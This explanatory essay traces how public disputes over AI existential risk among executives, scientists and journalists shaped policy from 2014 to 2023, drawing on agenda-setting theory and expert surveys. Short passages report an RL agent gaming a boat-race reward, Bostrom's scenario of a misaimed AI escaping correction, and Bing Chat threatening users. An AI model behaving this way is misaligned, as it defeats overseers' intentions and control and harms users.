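# How disagreement among executives, scientists and journalists shaped AI risk as a policy issue, 2014–2023

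## What it means for an issue to reach the policy agenda

Between 2014 and 2023, technology executives, AI researchers and journalists argued in public about whether advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity and whether governments should act. Some, such as the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, warned of an existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, caused by AI that escapes human control. Others, such as Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg, thought the warnings irresponsible. Still others wanted attention on present harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost work caused by AI already in use. For most of those years, governments did little about the extinction question. Then, in little more than a year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Britain held an international summit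 on AI safety, the US president signed an executive order on AI, and European Union negotiators agreed on an AI Act.

People disagree about how the dispute among executives, scientists and journalists affected AI risk as a policy issue. Some think it delayed action, because seeing experts disagree gave politicians a reason to wait. Others think it brought the issue to governments' attention. Sceptics of both views think it mattered little compared with events such as ChatGPT's release, and some critics think it drew attention to the wrong risks. Much of the apparent conflict between these views comes from people meaning different things by "policy".

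The policy agenda is the short list of problems that officials are actively working on at a given time. An issue can get heavy newspaper coverage without reaching the agenda, and it can stay on the agenda for years without producing a law. A minister puts a risk on the agenda by assigning civil servants to do something about it, not just by answering an interviewer's question about it.

Passing a law or creating a new institution is a separate step from reaching the agenda, and different people are in charge of it. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reviews several models of this step. In one, agenda setting produces only a commitment to act, not a finished proposal, and politicians then bargain over whether anything follows. Party numbers and veto powers matter more at that stage than headlines do. So "the warnings worked" might mean that they made news, led a committee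 to hold an inquiry, or changed a statute, and each claim needs its own evidence.

### How issues get there

In the best-known account, the American political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that three streams of activity go on around government more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that government should solve, often after a sudden, visible event, such as an accident, draws attention to it (a "focusing event"). In the policy stream, specialists work up remedies, sometimes long before anyone in power wants one. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. An issue reaches the agenda when somebody joins the three streams during a policy window, a brief period when a recognised problem, an available remedy and favourable politics coincide. According to Baumgartner and Jones's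 *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), America's cities had such a window in the early 1960s and later dropped off the national agenda.

A focusing event needs other conditions to open a policy window. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that much depends on how clear the event's causes and harms are, and on whether organised groups are ready to use it. Critics also complain that Kingdon's framework is too flexible to test. This criticism is relevant here because, after the fact, almost any success can be explained as a window that someone used well, and almost any failure as a window that closed.

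Kingdon explains why issues move better than he explains why most of them stay still for decades. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones address the second question. They argue that a small circle of officials and interested firms often holds a policy monopoly, controlling both the institutions that make decisions and the accepted picture of what the issue is about. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, explains that such circles keep others out by presenting the issue as already solved, dull or too technical for them. Policy then stays stable for a long time, until excluded groups find a rival picture of the issue and a more sympathetic place to press it, such as a court or a different committee, and a burst of change follows. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to be "too cheap to meter"; two decades later they thought it dangerous, and the industry lost its protected position as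 its image worsened. Cairney adds that the burst need not be a single event, since one event can set off a process that runs for years.

*Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957) explains why outsiders enter a dispute. If Harry joins a fight between Tom and Dick, the fight changes no matter what Harry does. The scope of a conflict, meaning the range of people drawn into it, can therefore decide who wins. So whoever is winning in private wants to keep the matter private, and the loser has every reason to appeal to the public or the government. Schattschneider's example was the migration of Black Americans, which turned race relations from a regional question into a national one.

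In the same lecture, Schattschneider argued that conflicts compete and that big ones displace small ones. He thought the greatest danger to a cause was a larger quarrel about something else, which takes away its audience. The complaint that talk of extinction crowded out present harms is an argument of this kind.

These theories differ on what a public quarrel among experts should do. If Schattschneider is right, it widens the audience and makes government involvement more likely. But Cairney lists political forces that cancel each other out as one reason policy stays the same. An expert quarrel could have either effect, or one and then the other, and theory alone can't settle which happened with AI.

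Disputes usually reach the public through journalists. In 1968 the communication researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most. The answers closely matched the issues that the voters' news media covered most. This finding founded research on media agenda-setting, the idea that news coverage influences which issues people think about, if not what they think about them. But the study made a single comparison in one town at one time, as the 1982 article *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* pointed out, and researchers were still arguing about whether coverage influenced public concern or the reverse.

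Later studies followed coverage and opinion over time. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes one from Texas, where the share of people who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third between 1992 and 1994, while the crime rate was falling. Issue salience, or how important people rate an issue compared with others, tracked newspaper coverage of crime, with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation was higher, at 0.78, with the number of stories that framed crime as a threat to the ordinary person. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some aspects and so suggests a cause and a remedy.

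The Texas study measured the effect of news on the public. Weaver and colleagues treat the question of whether news influences officials as a separate line of research.

### Elite disagreement and party polarisation

The remaining theory concerns how people form opinions on an issue once they have heard of it. On most unfamiliar questions they have no settled view, so they adopt one from a leader they trust, whose signal is called an elite cue. The political scientist John Zaller built the standard model in 1992. In it, people who follow politics receive more messages, accept those that fit their existing loyalties, and answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind. According to *Public Opinion*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) (Caughey, 2013), the best-informed citizens are therefore the most supportive when leaders agree and the most divided when leaders disagree.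 Opinion on the Vietnam War moved from the first pattern in 1964 to the second by 1970.

In Zaller's model, a loud dispute among scientists does not have to put the parties on opposite sides. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, moved further from that conclusion by giving up his earlier book's idea that science-minded experts are the main starters of party positions. He gave a larger role to interest groups, political intellectuals and perhaps ambitious politicians. Party leaders also choose their cues partly by guessing what the public will want, so the public has some influence on them.

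Elite disagreement is open dispute among people with unusual access to media or government, which for AI means executives, scientists and journalists. Party polarisation is a division of opinion or votes along party lines, and an issue can have either without the other.

| | Parties not clearly divided | Parties divided |
|---|---|---|
| **Elites openly disagree** | Vietnam War, late 1960s | Government health insurance in the US, 2008 |
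| **Elites mostly agree, or one side stays quiet** | Child abuse | Iraq War, 2003 |

The Vietnam War split hawks from doves, and both parties had many of each. On health insurance, party leaders disagreed, and the 2008 survey that Zaller analysed showed their voters dividing along the same lines, the best-informed most of all. Even when everyone agrees that something is bad, a government must still decide what to do about it. Child abuse has no respectable defenders, as Baumgartner and Jones observe, but people can still disagree over whether to respond with education or punishment.

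Iraq differs from the other cases and is the least certain of them. Caughey reports Adam Berinsky's argument that citizens did not need to hear opposing leaders to take sides. Democrats could infer where they stood because President George W. Bush was making the case for war. The war had critics with access to newspapers, so the example applies only to the relative quiet of leading Democrats, and only roughly. It still suggests that if a party divide over AI appears, the scientists' dispute need not have caused it.

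### How to tell whether a dispute changed policy

The order of events can rule out a claim that a scientist's warning led a government to act on AI risk, since a warning published in May did not cause a decision taken in March. It is much weaker evidence that a warning did cause a later decision. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested whether attention to AI in one group helped to predict later attention in another, beyond what the second group's own past attention would predict. The data were about 4.9 million Twitter messages on AI from the American public, 1,477 from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Public attention to AI did predict attention in Congress. When Schiff separated the messages by frame, this held for messages about AI's economic side but not for those about its ethics. Schiff cautions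 that the result falls short of strict causation. A new product, for example, could draw the public's attention first and that of Congress a few days later, without either having influenced the other.

Officials also put their reasons in writing. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff 2023) examines 63 documents on AI strategy, dating from 2016 to 2020, that the US government had gathered. Ethical concerns appeared often in the general statements, but the events and figures that officials cited were overwhelmingly economic or geopolitical, and most of the concrete proposals were traditional ones for research money, access to data and more skilled workers. Counting mentions of ethics would therefore have overstated its influence, and counting mentions of extinction carries the same risk.

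The reasons officials record can also mislead, because they are written to persuade. A minister may quote an eminent scientist because the scientist was convincing, or because the quotation supports a decision already made for other reasons. Private papers would help researchers tell which, but British cabinet papers normally stay closed for twenty years.

Comparing countries avoids some of this problem. The dispute over AI took place largely in English and online, so officials in London, Washington and Brussels could all follow it at about the same time. If they acted differently, the dispute alone cannot explain why, and researchers have to look at institutions, parties and industries. The dispute might still have mattered in all three places. But three governments are a small sample, and they watched one another closely, so their decisions were not independent.

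Nobody can rerun the decade without the dispute, and its absence could mean either that nobody prominent raised the alarm about AI risk or that someone did and the experts all agreed. People who say the dispute put AI risk on the agenda are comparing history with the first possibility, and people who say it caused delay are comparing history with the second, so they could both be right. Delay is also much harder to document, since a government that founds an institute issues a press release, while a government that decides to wait usually issues nothing. A scarcity of documented delay is therefore weaker evidence that the dispute caused no delay than a scarcity of documented action would be that it had no influence.

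### Main events, 2014–2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | Elon Musk tells an audience at MIT that AI is probably humanity's biggest existential threat |
| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter on robust and beneficial AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* |
| July 2017 | Musk urges US governors to regulate AI early; Mark Zuckerberg calls doomsday warnings irresponsible |
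| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | A Future of Life Institute letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
| March 2023 | The British government publishes a white paper on AI regulation |
| May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies before a US Senate subcommittee |
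| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| October 2023 | President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act |

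## The public dispute of 2014–2023: who said what

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. He used the term for an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. He argued that people might build one, give it a goal that did not quite capture what they wanted, and then be unable to correct it. This could go badly even if the machine had no malice. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes a harmless example from OpenAI, where researchers trained a system to win points in a boat-racing game and it won them by spinning in circles and ramming other boats. Bostrom worried about the same kind of mistake in a machine that could outthink the people trying to switch it off.

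### Warnings and first replies, 2014–2016

On 2 August 2014 Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". At MIT in October, he called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat and compared building it to summoning a demon. Reporters led with the demon comparison, as Kedmey did in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014). But Musk had also said he was "increasingly inclined" to want regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international, according to the longer quotation published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

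The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within weeks in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), telling readers to relax. He argued that computers had become good at jobs such as telling whether a picture shows a cat, and that people were mistaking this for progress towards a machine with a will of its own. He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". *Human-level AI always 25 years away* (2014) quoted this line.

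On 19 November 2014, Zuckerberg had Musk to dinner at his house in Palo Alto with two of Facebook's AI researchers and two other executives, and the Facebook side tried to convince Musk that he was wrong. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk told them, according to Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. The dinner became public only when Metz reported it in 2018. LeCun is the only guest Metz names as a source, and neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the evening in detail, so the account probably favours Facebook's side. A few weeks after the dinner, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

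In December, asked about the software he used to speak, Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself ever faster while humans evolved slowly. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also included a less gloomy opinion from Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter was betting that AI would do good, but he expected full AI within a few decades and said nobody could know whether it would help us, ignore us or destroy us.

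In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It recommends research to make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and mentions neither extinction nor regulation. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counts more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. Musk, Hawking and Bostrom signed it. LeCun also signed, despite his arguing at dinner, as did Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, who became one of the most persistent critics of the warnings. Signing the letter did not therefore imply a fear of extinction, though headlines such as Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* suggested it did.

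Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, joined the dispute later that month. Answering questions on Reddit, he said that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, and that "a few decades after that" their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He said he didn't understand why some people were unconcerned. The week before, he had told an interviewer that he was not trying to slow anything down, according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). A year later, a Reddit user asked him whether governments should regulate AI. He replied that he hadn't seen "any concrete proposal" for how to do it, though he thought it worth discussing, according to Hutt's *Bill Gates on Reddit* (2016). He described the danger as a few people controlling a very intelligent platform. Gates attributed this view to Musk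 and Hawking, but Hawking had warned about machines that no one controlled.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the comparison that critics of the warnings repeated most. He told the interviewer in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. He worried more about jobs. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that fears of killer AI were already causing policy makers "to misallocate resources to address a phantom", but he gave no example. Others shared his impatience, including the Washington think tank that gave its mock Luddite Award to people who warned of an AI apocalypse.

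By May 2015 people were arguing over who counted as an expert. The writer Ramez Naam pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and quoted some researchers who were unworried. One of them, Etzioni, said that the frightening picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", when a machine can be very good at solving problems without setting any goals for itself. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded with a list of senior researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term leap in machine intelligence. A politician comparing the two lists could have learned that eminent people disagreed, but not how many were on each side.

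### Musk against Zuckerberg, 2017–2018

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought many of these people together at Asilomar, in California, where geneticists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of their work. LeCun, Etzioni and Bostrom attended, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. A moderator asked nine panellists in turn whether superintelligence was possible. Each said yes until it was Musk's turn. He said no as a joke, and the audience laughed. The panel was not a random sample, but it suggests that the people who took the subject seriously enough to attend were not divided mainly over whether superintelligence was possible.

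Musk took his case to politicians on 15 July, at the summer meeting of the US National Governors Association. Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked him whether robots would take everyone's jobs. According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, Musk said that people should be "really concerned" about AI and that he kept "sounding the alarm bell", but that they wouldn't know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street. He wanted regulation before any disaster. The Californian broadcaster KQED reported that he called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and said that waiting to react would be too late, though he complained that regulation in general was "irksome". Within three weeks his message had softened, or at least become more practical, judging by the title of Korosec's *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study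 Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

Zuckerberg answered eight days after the governors' meeting, during a live video from his garden. He said he didn't understand the "naysayers" with their "doomsday scenarios" and thought them "pretty irresponsible". His reasons, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence*, were that AI would prevent car crashes and improve diagnosis of the sick. Someone arguing against AI, he said, was arguing against those benefits. But Musk had asked the governors to regulate AI, not to do without it. Zuckerberg barely addressed regulation, and Musk addressed it even less when he replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

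Plenty of specialists agreed with Zuckerberg. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, said that many of them had tried without success to educate Musk about real and imaginary dangers (Vanian, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*).

In March 2018, Brooks debated the writer and podcaster Sam Harris at a private conference that Amazon organised in Palm Springs. Harris said that a race to build AI might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. "This is something you have made up," said Brooks, who complained that nobody could prove the claim right or wrong. Etzioni then came up from the audience and spoke against Harris for three minutes. He said that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the idea of worrying about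 superintelligence now was "very much a fringe argument".

Hassabis, who was running one of the laboratories most likely to build the kind of AI Musk and Zuckerberg were arguing about, told Metz that he found both men's views extreme. He said the threat had not yet arrived, and he wanted to use the time to prepare for it.

### The second round, 2023

ChatGPT changed who was worried about AI. In March 2023, just over a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, which asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop. Musk signed again. So did Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, the co-author of the standard AI textbook.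 Besides raising the risk of extinction, the letter asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and take over people's jobs, and it called for new regulators and labels on synthetic content.

The pause letter also drew sharp criticism from people who, like its signatories, wanted more regulation. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors published a statement through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and they objected to being associated with its argument. They wrote that talk of powerful future minds hid what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking people's data, filling the world with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. They called for laws requiring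 companies to disclose how they built their systems and holding them accountable for the results. They agreed with the letter that synthetic content should be labelled, but thought a six-month pause aimed at hypothetical minds addressed the wrong problem.

In a joint online talk in April, LeCun and Ng argued against the pause. They were open to governments regulating products that use AI, but they objected to holding up research.

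Hinton had not signed the pause letter. At the beginning of May he announced that he had left Google, saying he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. On Twitter he guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He also said that Google had acted responsibly. Since 2014, Musk's critics had been able to say that the people raising the alarm were outsiders. Hinton's announcement carried weight because he was an insider whose students had built much of the field.

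On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Gates signed it, as did the heads of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The 2015 letter had attracted both camps by leaving extinction out. The new statement mentioned extinction but didn't say how to reduce the risk, so executives who wanted to keep building AI and professors who wanted a halt could both sign it.

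LeCun did not sign. In June he told reporters in Paris that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", and that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe, before anyone had invented one. Ng wrote on Twitter that the risks to humanity he thought of were pandemics, climate change and asteroids. He said AI would be part of the solution to all of them, so its development should speed up. In October he accused large technology companies of stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with freely available models.

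The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, used the strongest language. In his June essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error", arguing that software has no desires. He divided supporters of regulation into sincere believers and people who stood to profit from it. In October he wrote that slowing AI down would lead to preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder.

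The sides did agree on some points. After talking with Hinton in June, Ng said they both thought AI scientists needed to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists roughly had, to shape good policy. AI scientists didn't reach one that year.

### What the surveys measured

Etzioni had tried to settle the matter with data in 2016. He criticized the expert polls that Bostrom had used in *Superintelligence*, which put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, he objected that the people polled included members of a Greek AI association and attendees of a philosophy conference in Thessaloniki, and that Bostrom had not given the wording or response rates. So he polled the fellows of the AAAI, the main American AI association, which awards the title for long and significant contributions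 to the field.

Etzioni's poll gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when we would achieve it. Of the 193 fellows, 80 (41%) replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The article's title also claimed that experts don't think superintelligence is a threat, which the poll hadn't asked about.

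Etzioni's poll had not asked the experts whether they thought superintelligence was a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell replied that a date is not a judgement of risk. Two fellows might both expect superintelligence in 40 years, though one thinks it will be harmless and the other gives it a one-in-five chance of killing everybody. Both would tick "more than 25 years", and Etzioni would count both as unworried. Russell was worried, and he had ticked that box himself. Bostrom thought the experts' dates were, if anything, too early, and his book does not depend on superintelligence being near. Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's reasoning people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change, and that his headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence inevitable.

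They were right about what the poll could show. Dates still matter because, as Ng argued, work done centuries early may be wasted. Etzioni's categories couldn't show whether work now would be too early, either, because "more than 25 years" covers both 30 years, when starting now might be sensible, and 300, when it probably isn't.

Dafoe and Russell's evidence was also thin. They cited Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which polled groups including the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Only 29 of those 100 replied. More than half of the 29 gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad, but "bad" covers many outcomes short of extinction. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

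Larger surveys did ask about danger.

| Survey | Replies | When? | How dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 of 193 AAAI fellows | 67.5% say more than 25 years, 25% never | No question |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 machine-learning researchers | Even chance by 2061 | Median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Even chance by 2047 | Median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome |

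The dates in the lower two rows are for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, a less demanding standard than Bostrom's superintelligence. The example given for "extremely bad" was human extinction.

The views of AI researchers surveyed in 2016 fell between Etzioni's headline and Musk's alarm. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), two-thirds thought that Russell's version of the problem, in which a machine gives you exactly what you ask for instead of what you want, was at least moderately important. Only a third thought working on it was at least as valuable as working on other problems in the field. Nearly half wanted more safety research and 11% wanted less. These results were already public when Etzioni called the worry a fringe argument in 2018. They contradict the word "fringe" but are consistent with the narrower claim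 that most researchers saw no special urgency.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority, compared with 49% in 2016. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something as bad. 68% thought good outcomes were likelier than bad ones, and 55% believed public concern about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Many respondents evidently held several of these opinions at once. Nearly half of those who thought good outcomes likelier still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

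Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' expected date for human-level machines moved 13 years closer, but their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. These results support Dafoe and Russell's point better than anything in their article.

None of these percentages deserves much trust as a forecast. In 2016, researchers who had first considered particular occupations gave a 50% chance of automating all occupations within 90 years, while those whom AI Impacts asked directly about machines doing every task gave the same chance within 40 years. AI Impacts also warned that the median 5% might reflect people's difficulty with small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and people with strong forecasting records gave 0.38%. The surveys were still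 a better guide to what the profession thought than the rival lists were. But the results of the largest survey came out only in January 2024, too late for most governments that acted in 2023.

### Four questions in dispute

People who seemed to be on the same side often disagreed about something important, because the dispute covered four separate questions: how soon advanced AI would arrive, how dangerous it would be, whether to regulate it right away, and whose harms should take priority.

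On timing, Brooks and Ng spoke of centuries, Gates of decades, and Hinton, by 2023, of perhaps 5 to 20 years. Some people who expected a long wait were still concerned. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of safety research said they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but they wanted to start safety work anyway because they thought it would take decades. Even Musk said in January 2015 that the timeframe was "not immediate", as TheBlaze (2015) reported. Much of what Brooks and Etzioni said about the limits of current systems was therefore true but did not answer these people's concerns. It was a better reply to anyone who wanted emergency measures.

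The deeper disagreement was about the danger itself. Bostrom, Russell and later Hinton thought that a sufficiently capable machine with slightly wrong goals could escape correction. Etzioni, LeCun and Andreessen thought that this wrongly attributed human ambition to a tool. LeCun expected human-level machines eventually, but thought that engineers would make them safe as they built them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and 2026. Two-thirds of the basic disagreements about existential risk concerned causes or forecasts, 19% concerned present facts and only 11% concerned values. For instance, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but differ over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures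 to keep up, and whether anyone could recover from a failure. One host's guests are an unusual sample, but the finding fits the disputes of 2014 to 2018, in which nobody defended extinction.

People divided along different lines over whether to regulate now. Musk wanted rules early. Gates shared his fear but had seen no workable proposal. The 2015 signatories asked only for research, though some of them, including Bengio and Russell, asked for a moratorium eight years later. Altman signed the extinction statement and asked the US Senate for a licensing system, but not for a pause. Gebru and Bender considered the extinction story a distraction but wanted binding rules at once, so on this question they were closer to Musk than to LeCun. Zuckerberg and Andreessen feared the harm that delay would cause. Researchers were too divided to give anyone a clear mandate. When Grace and colleagues asked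 them what pace of progress would make them most hopeful, 35% chose slower than the current speed and 39% chose faster.

The remaining question is whose harms should come first, and evidence about superintelligence can't answer it. Ng put lost jobs ahead of killer machines. Zuckerberg emphasized the patients and drivers whom AI might save. DAIR put exploited workers and people whose data companies had taken ahead of hypothetical future generations. These are partly value judgements, and Koçak and colleagues would mostly miss them because they compare opposing arguments within one topic, while this dispute is about which topic deserves attention. The 2023 survey gives DAIR some support. Asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information and 71% for worsening inequality. A catastrophe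 from an AI with badly set goals ranked seventh of eleven for extreme concern. But respondents could rate several scenarios as extreme, and they didn't have to choose which one a minister should deal with first.

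## The view that disagreement gave governments a reason to wait

Few officials can judge technical claims, such as whether a superintelligent machine would let people switch it off, so they look for agreement among experts. If the experts are contradicting one another in the newspapers, officials can put off a decision and justify the delay as prudent. They rarely lose their jobs for waiting for clearer science. Companies that would have to obey new rules gain from each year without them, so they have a reason to publicise the doubts, fund the doubters' research or ask for more evidence.

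Disagreement can give governments a reason to wait without anyone lying. A professor may doubt the danger for good reasons, a company may repeat the doubt because it is convenient, and an official may accept it because it sounds respectable.

US agencies have instructions that encourage them to wait for the experts. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 memorandum in which the Biden administration committed agencies to "evidence-based decisions", and finds the same logic in a directive from an administration with very different views on regulation. Such rules favour whoever can supply or withhold evidence. Earlier work reviewed in the paper calls one version of this problem "information capture", in which regulated companies use the volume and complexity of technical information to gain control over decisions.

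Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, make the fullest case that asking for proof can cause harmful delay. They argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Bing Chat began threatening some users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. There is also no record of a new kind of disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. Worse, a government that waits for evidence before requiring disclosure may prolong its own doubt, because the rule it is putting off would produce that evidence.

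### Doubt as a political tool

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met to discuss scientific findings about smoking. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, they decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. A year later, a cancer doctor still told Congress not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues describe industries using similar arguments about acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

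Politicised scepticism is doubt, sincere or not, that people promote about a risk to prevent regulation. In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group, published a paper on whether this could happen with superintelligence. The institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* summarises the paper. Baum himself counted public scepticism as political if the speaker's aim was something other than a better understanding of the subject. That includes a company trying to avoid regulation, but also a professor trying to protect the field's reputation and grants.

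Baum compared AI with tobacco, fossil fuels and industrial chemicals that damage the nervous system, where sceptics mostly addressed officials and the public and did not need to persuade other scientists. He thought the same strategy would be unusually effective for AI, partly because some of the world's richest companies, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, had projects aimed at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across many subjects. These companies could afford a campaign as big as the tobacco industry's and ran the services through which many people got their news.

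The people who best understood the technology were also building it, which gave them a conflict of interest in judging its risks. Many academics were sceptical for a different reason. AI had lost funding after earlier promises failed, most painfully in Britain after the Lighthill report of 1973, and researchers who remembered this disliked grand predictions. Their scepticism would be more persuasive because no company was paying them to express it.

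Baum's last reason was that the uncertainty might never go away. A laboratory experiment can demonstrate the basic physics of global warming, but intelligence has no comparably simple theory, and fully testing a dangerous superintelligence might cause the catastrophe.

Baum found little politicised scepticism about AI risk in 2018. A survey of 45 artificial general intelligence projects had found only two that dismissed the risks. Some researchers did seem to be protecting their field, and a few executives had said things that suited their companies. One observer guessed that Zuckerberg dismissed the danger because Facebook needed people to think of software as friendly, though Baum admitted this might be conjecture. In *October Newsletter*, Baum expected much more politicised scepticism if regulation became a serious prospect.

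He also pointed out that companies could instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation. This may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to test. If doubt and concern both count as signs that a company wants to avoid regulation, we can't learn much from its public statements about whether it does.

Two years later, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) warned that society might fail to deal with existential risk because people could no longer discuss it properly. One possible cause was politicisation, in which arguments about the risk become tied to political ideologies, as beliefs about climate change have in the United States. They cited Baum, though his subject, the promotion of doubt, was slightly different, because a company can promote doubt for years without either political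 party adopting it as a position.

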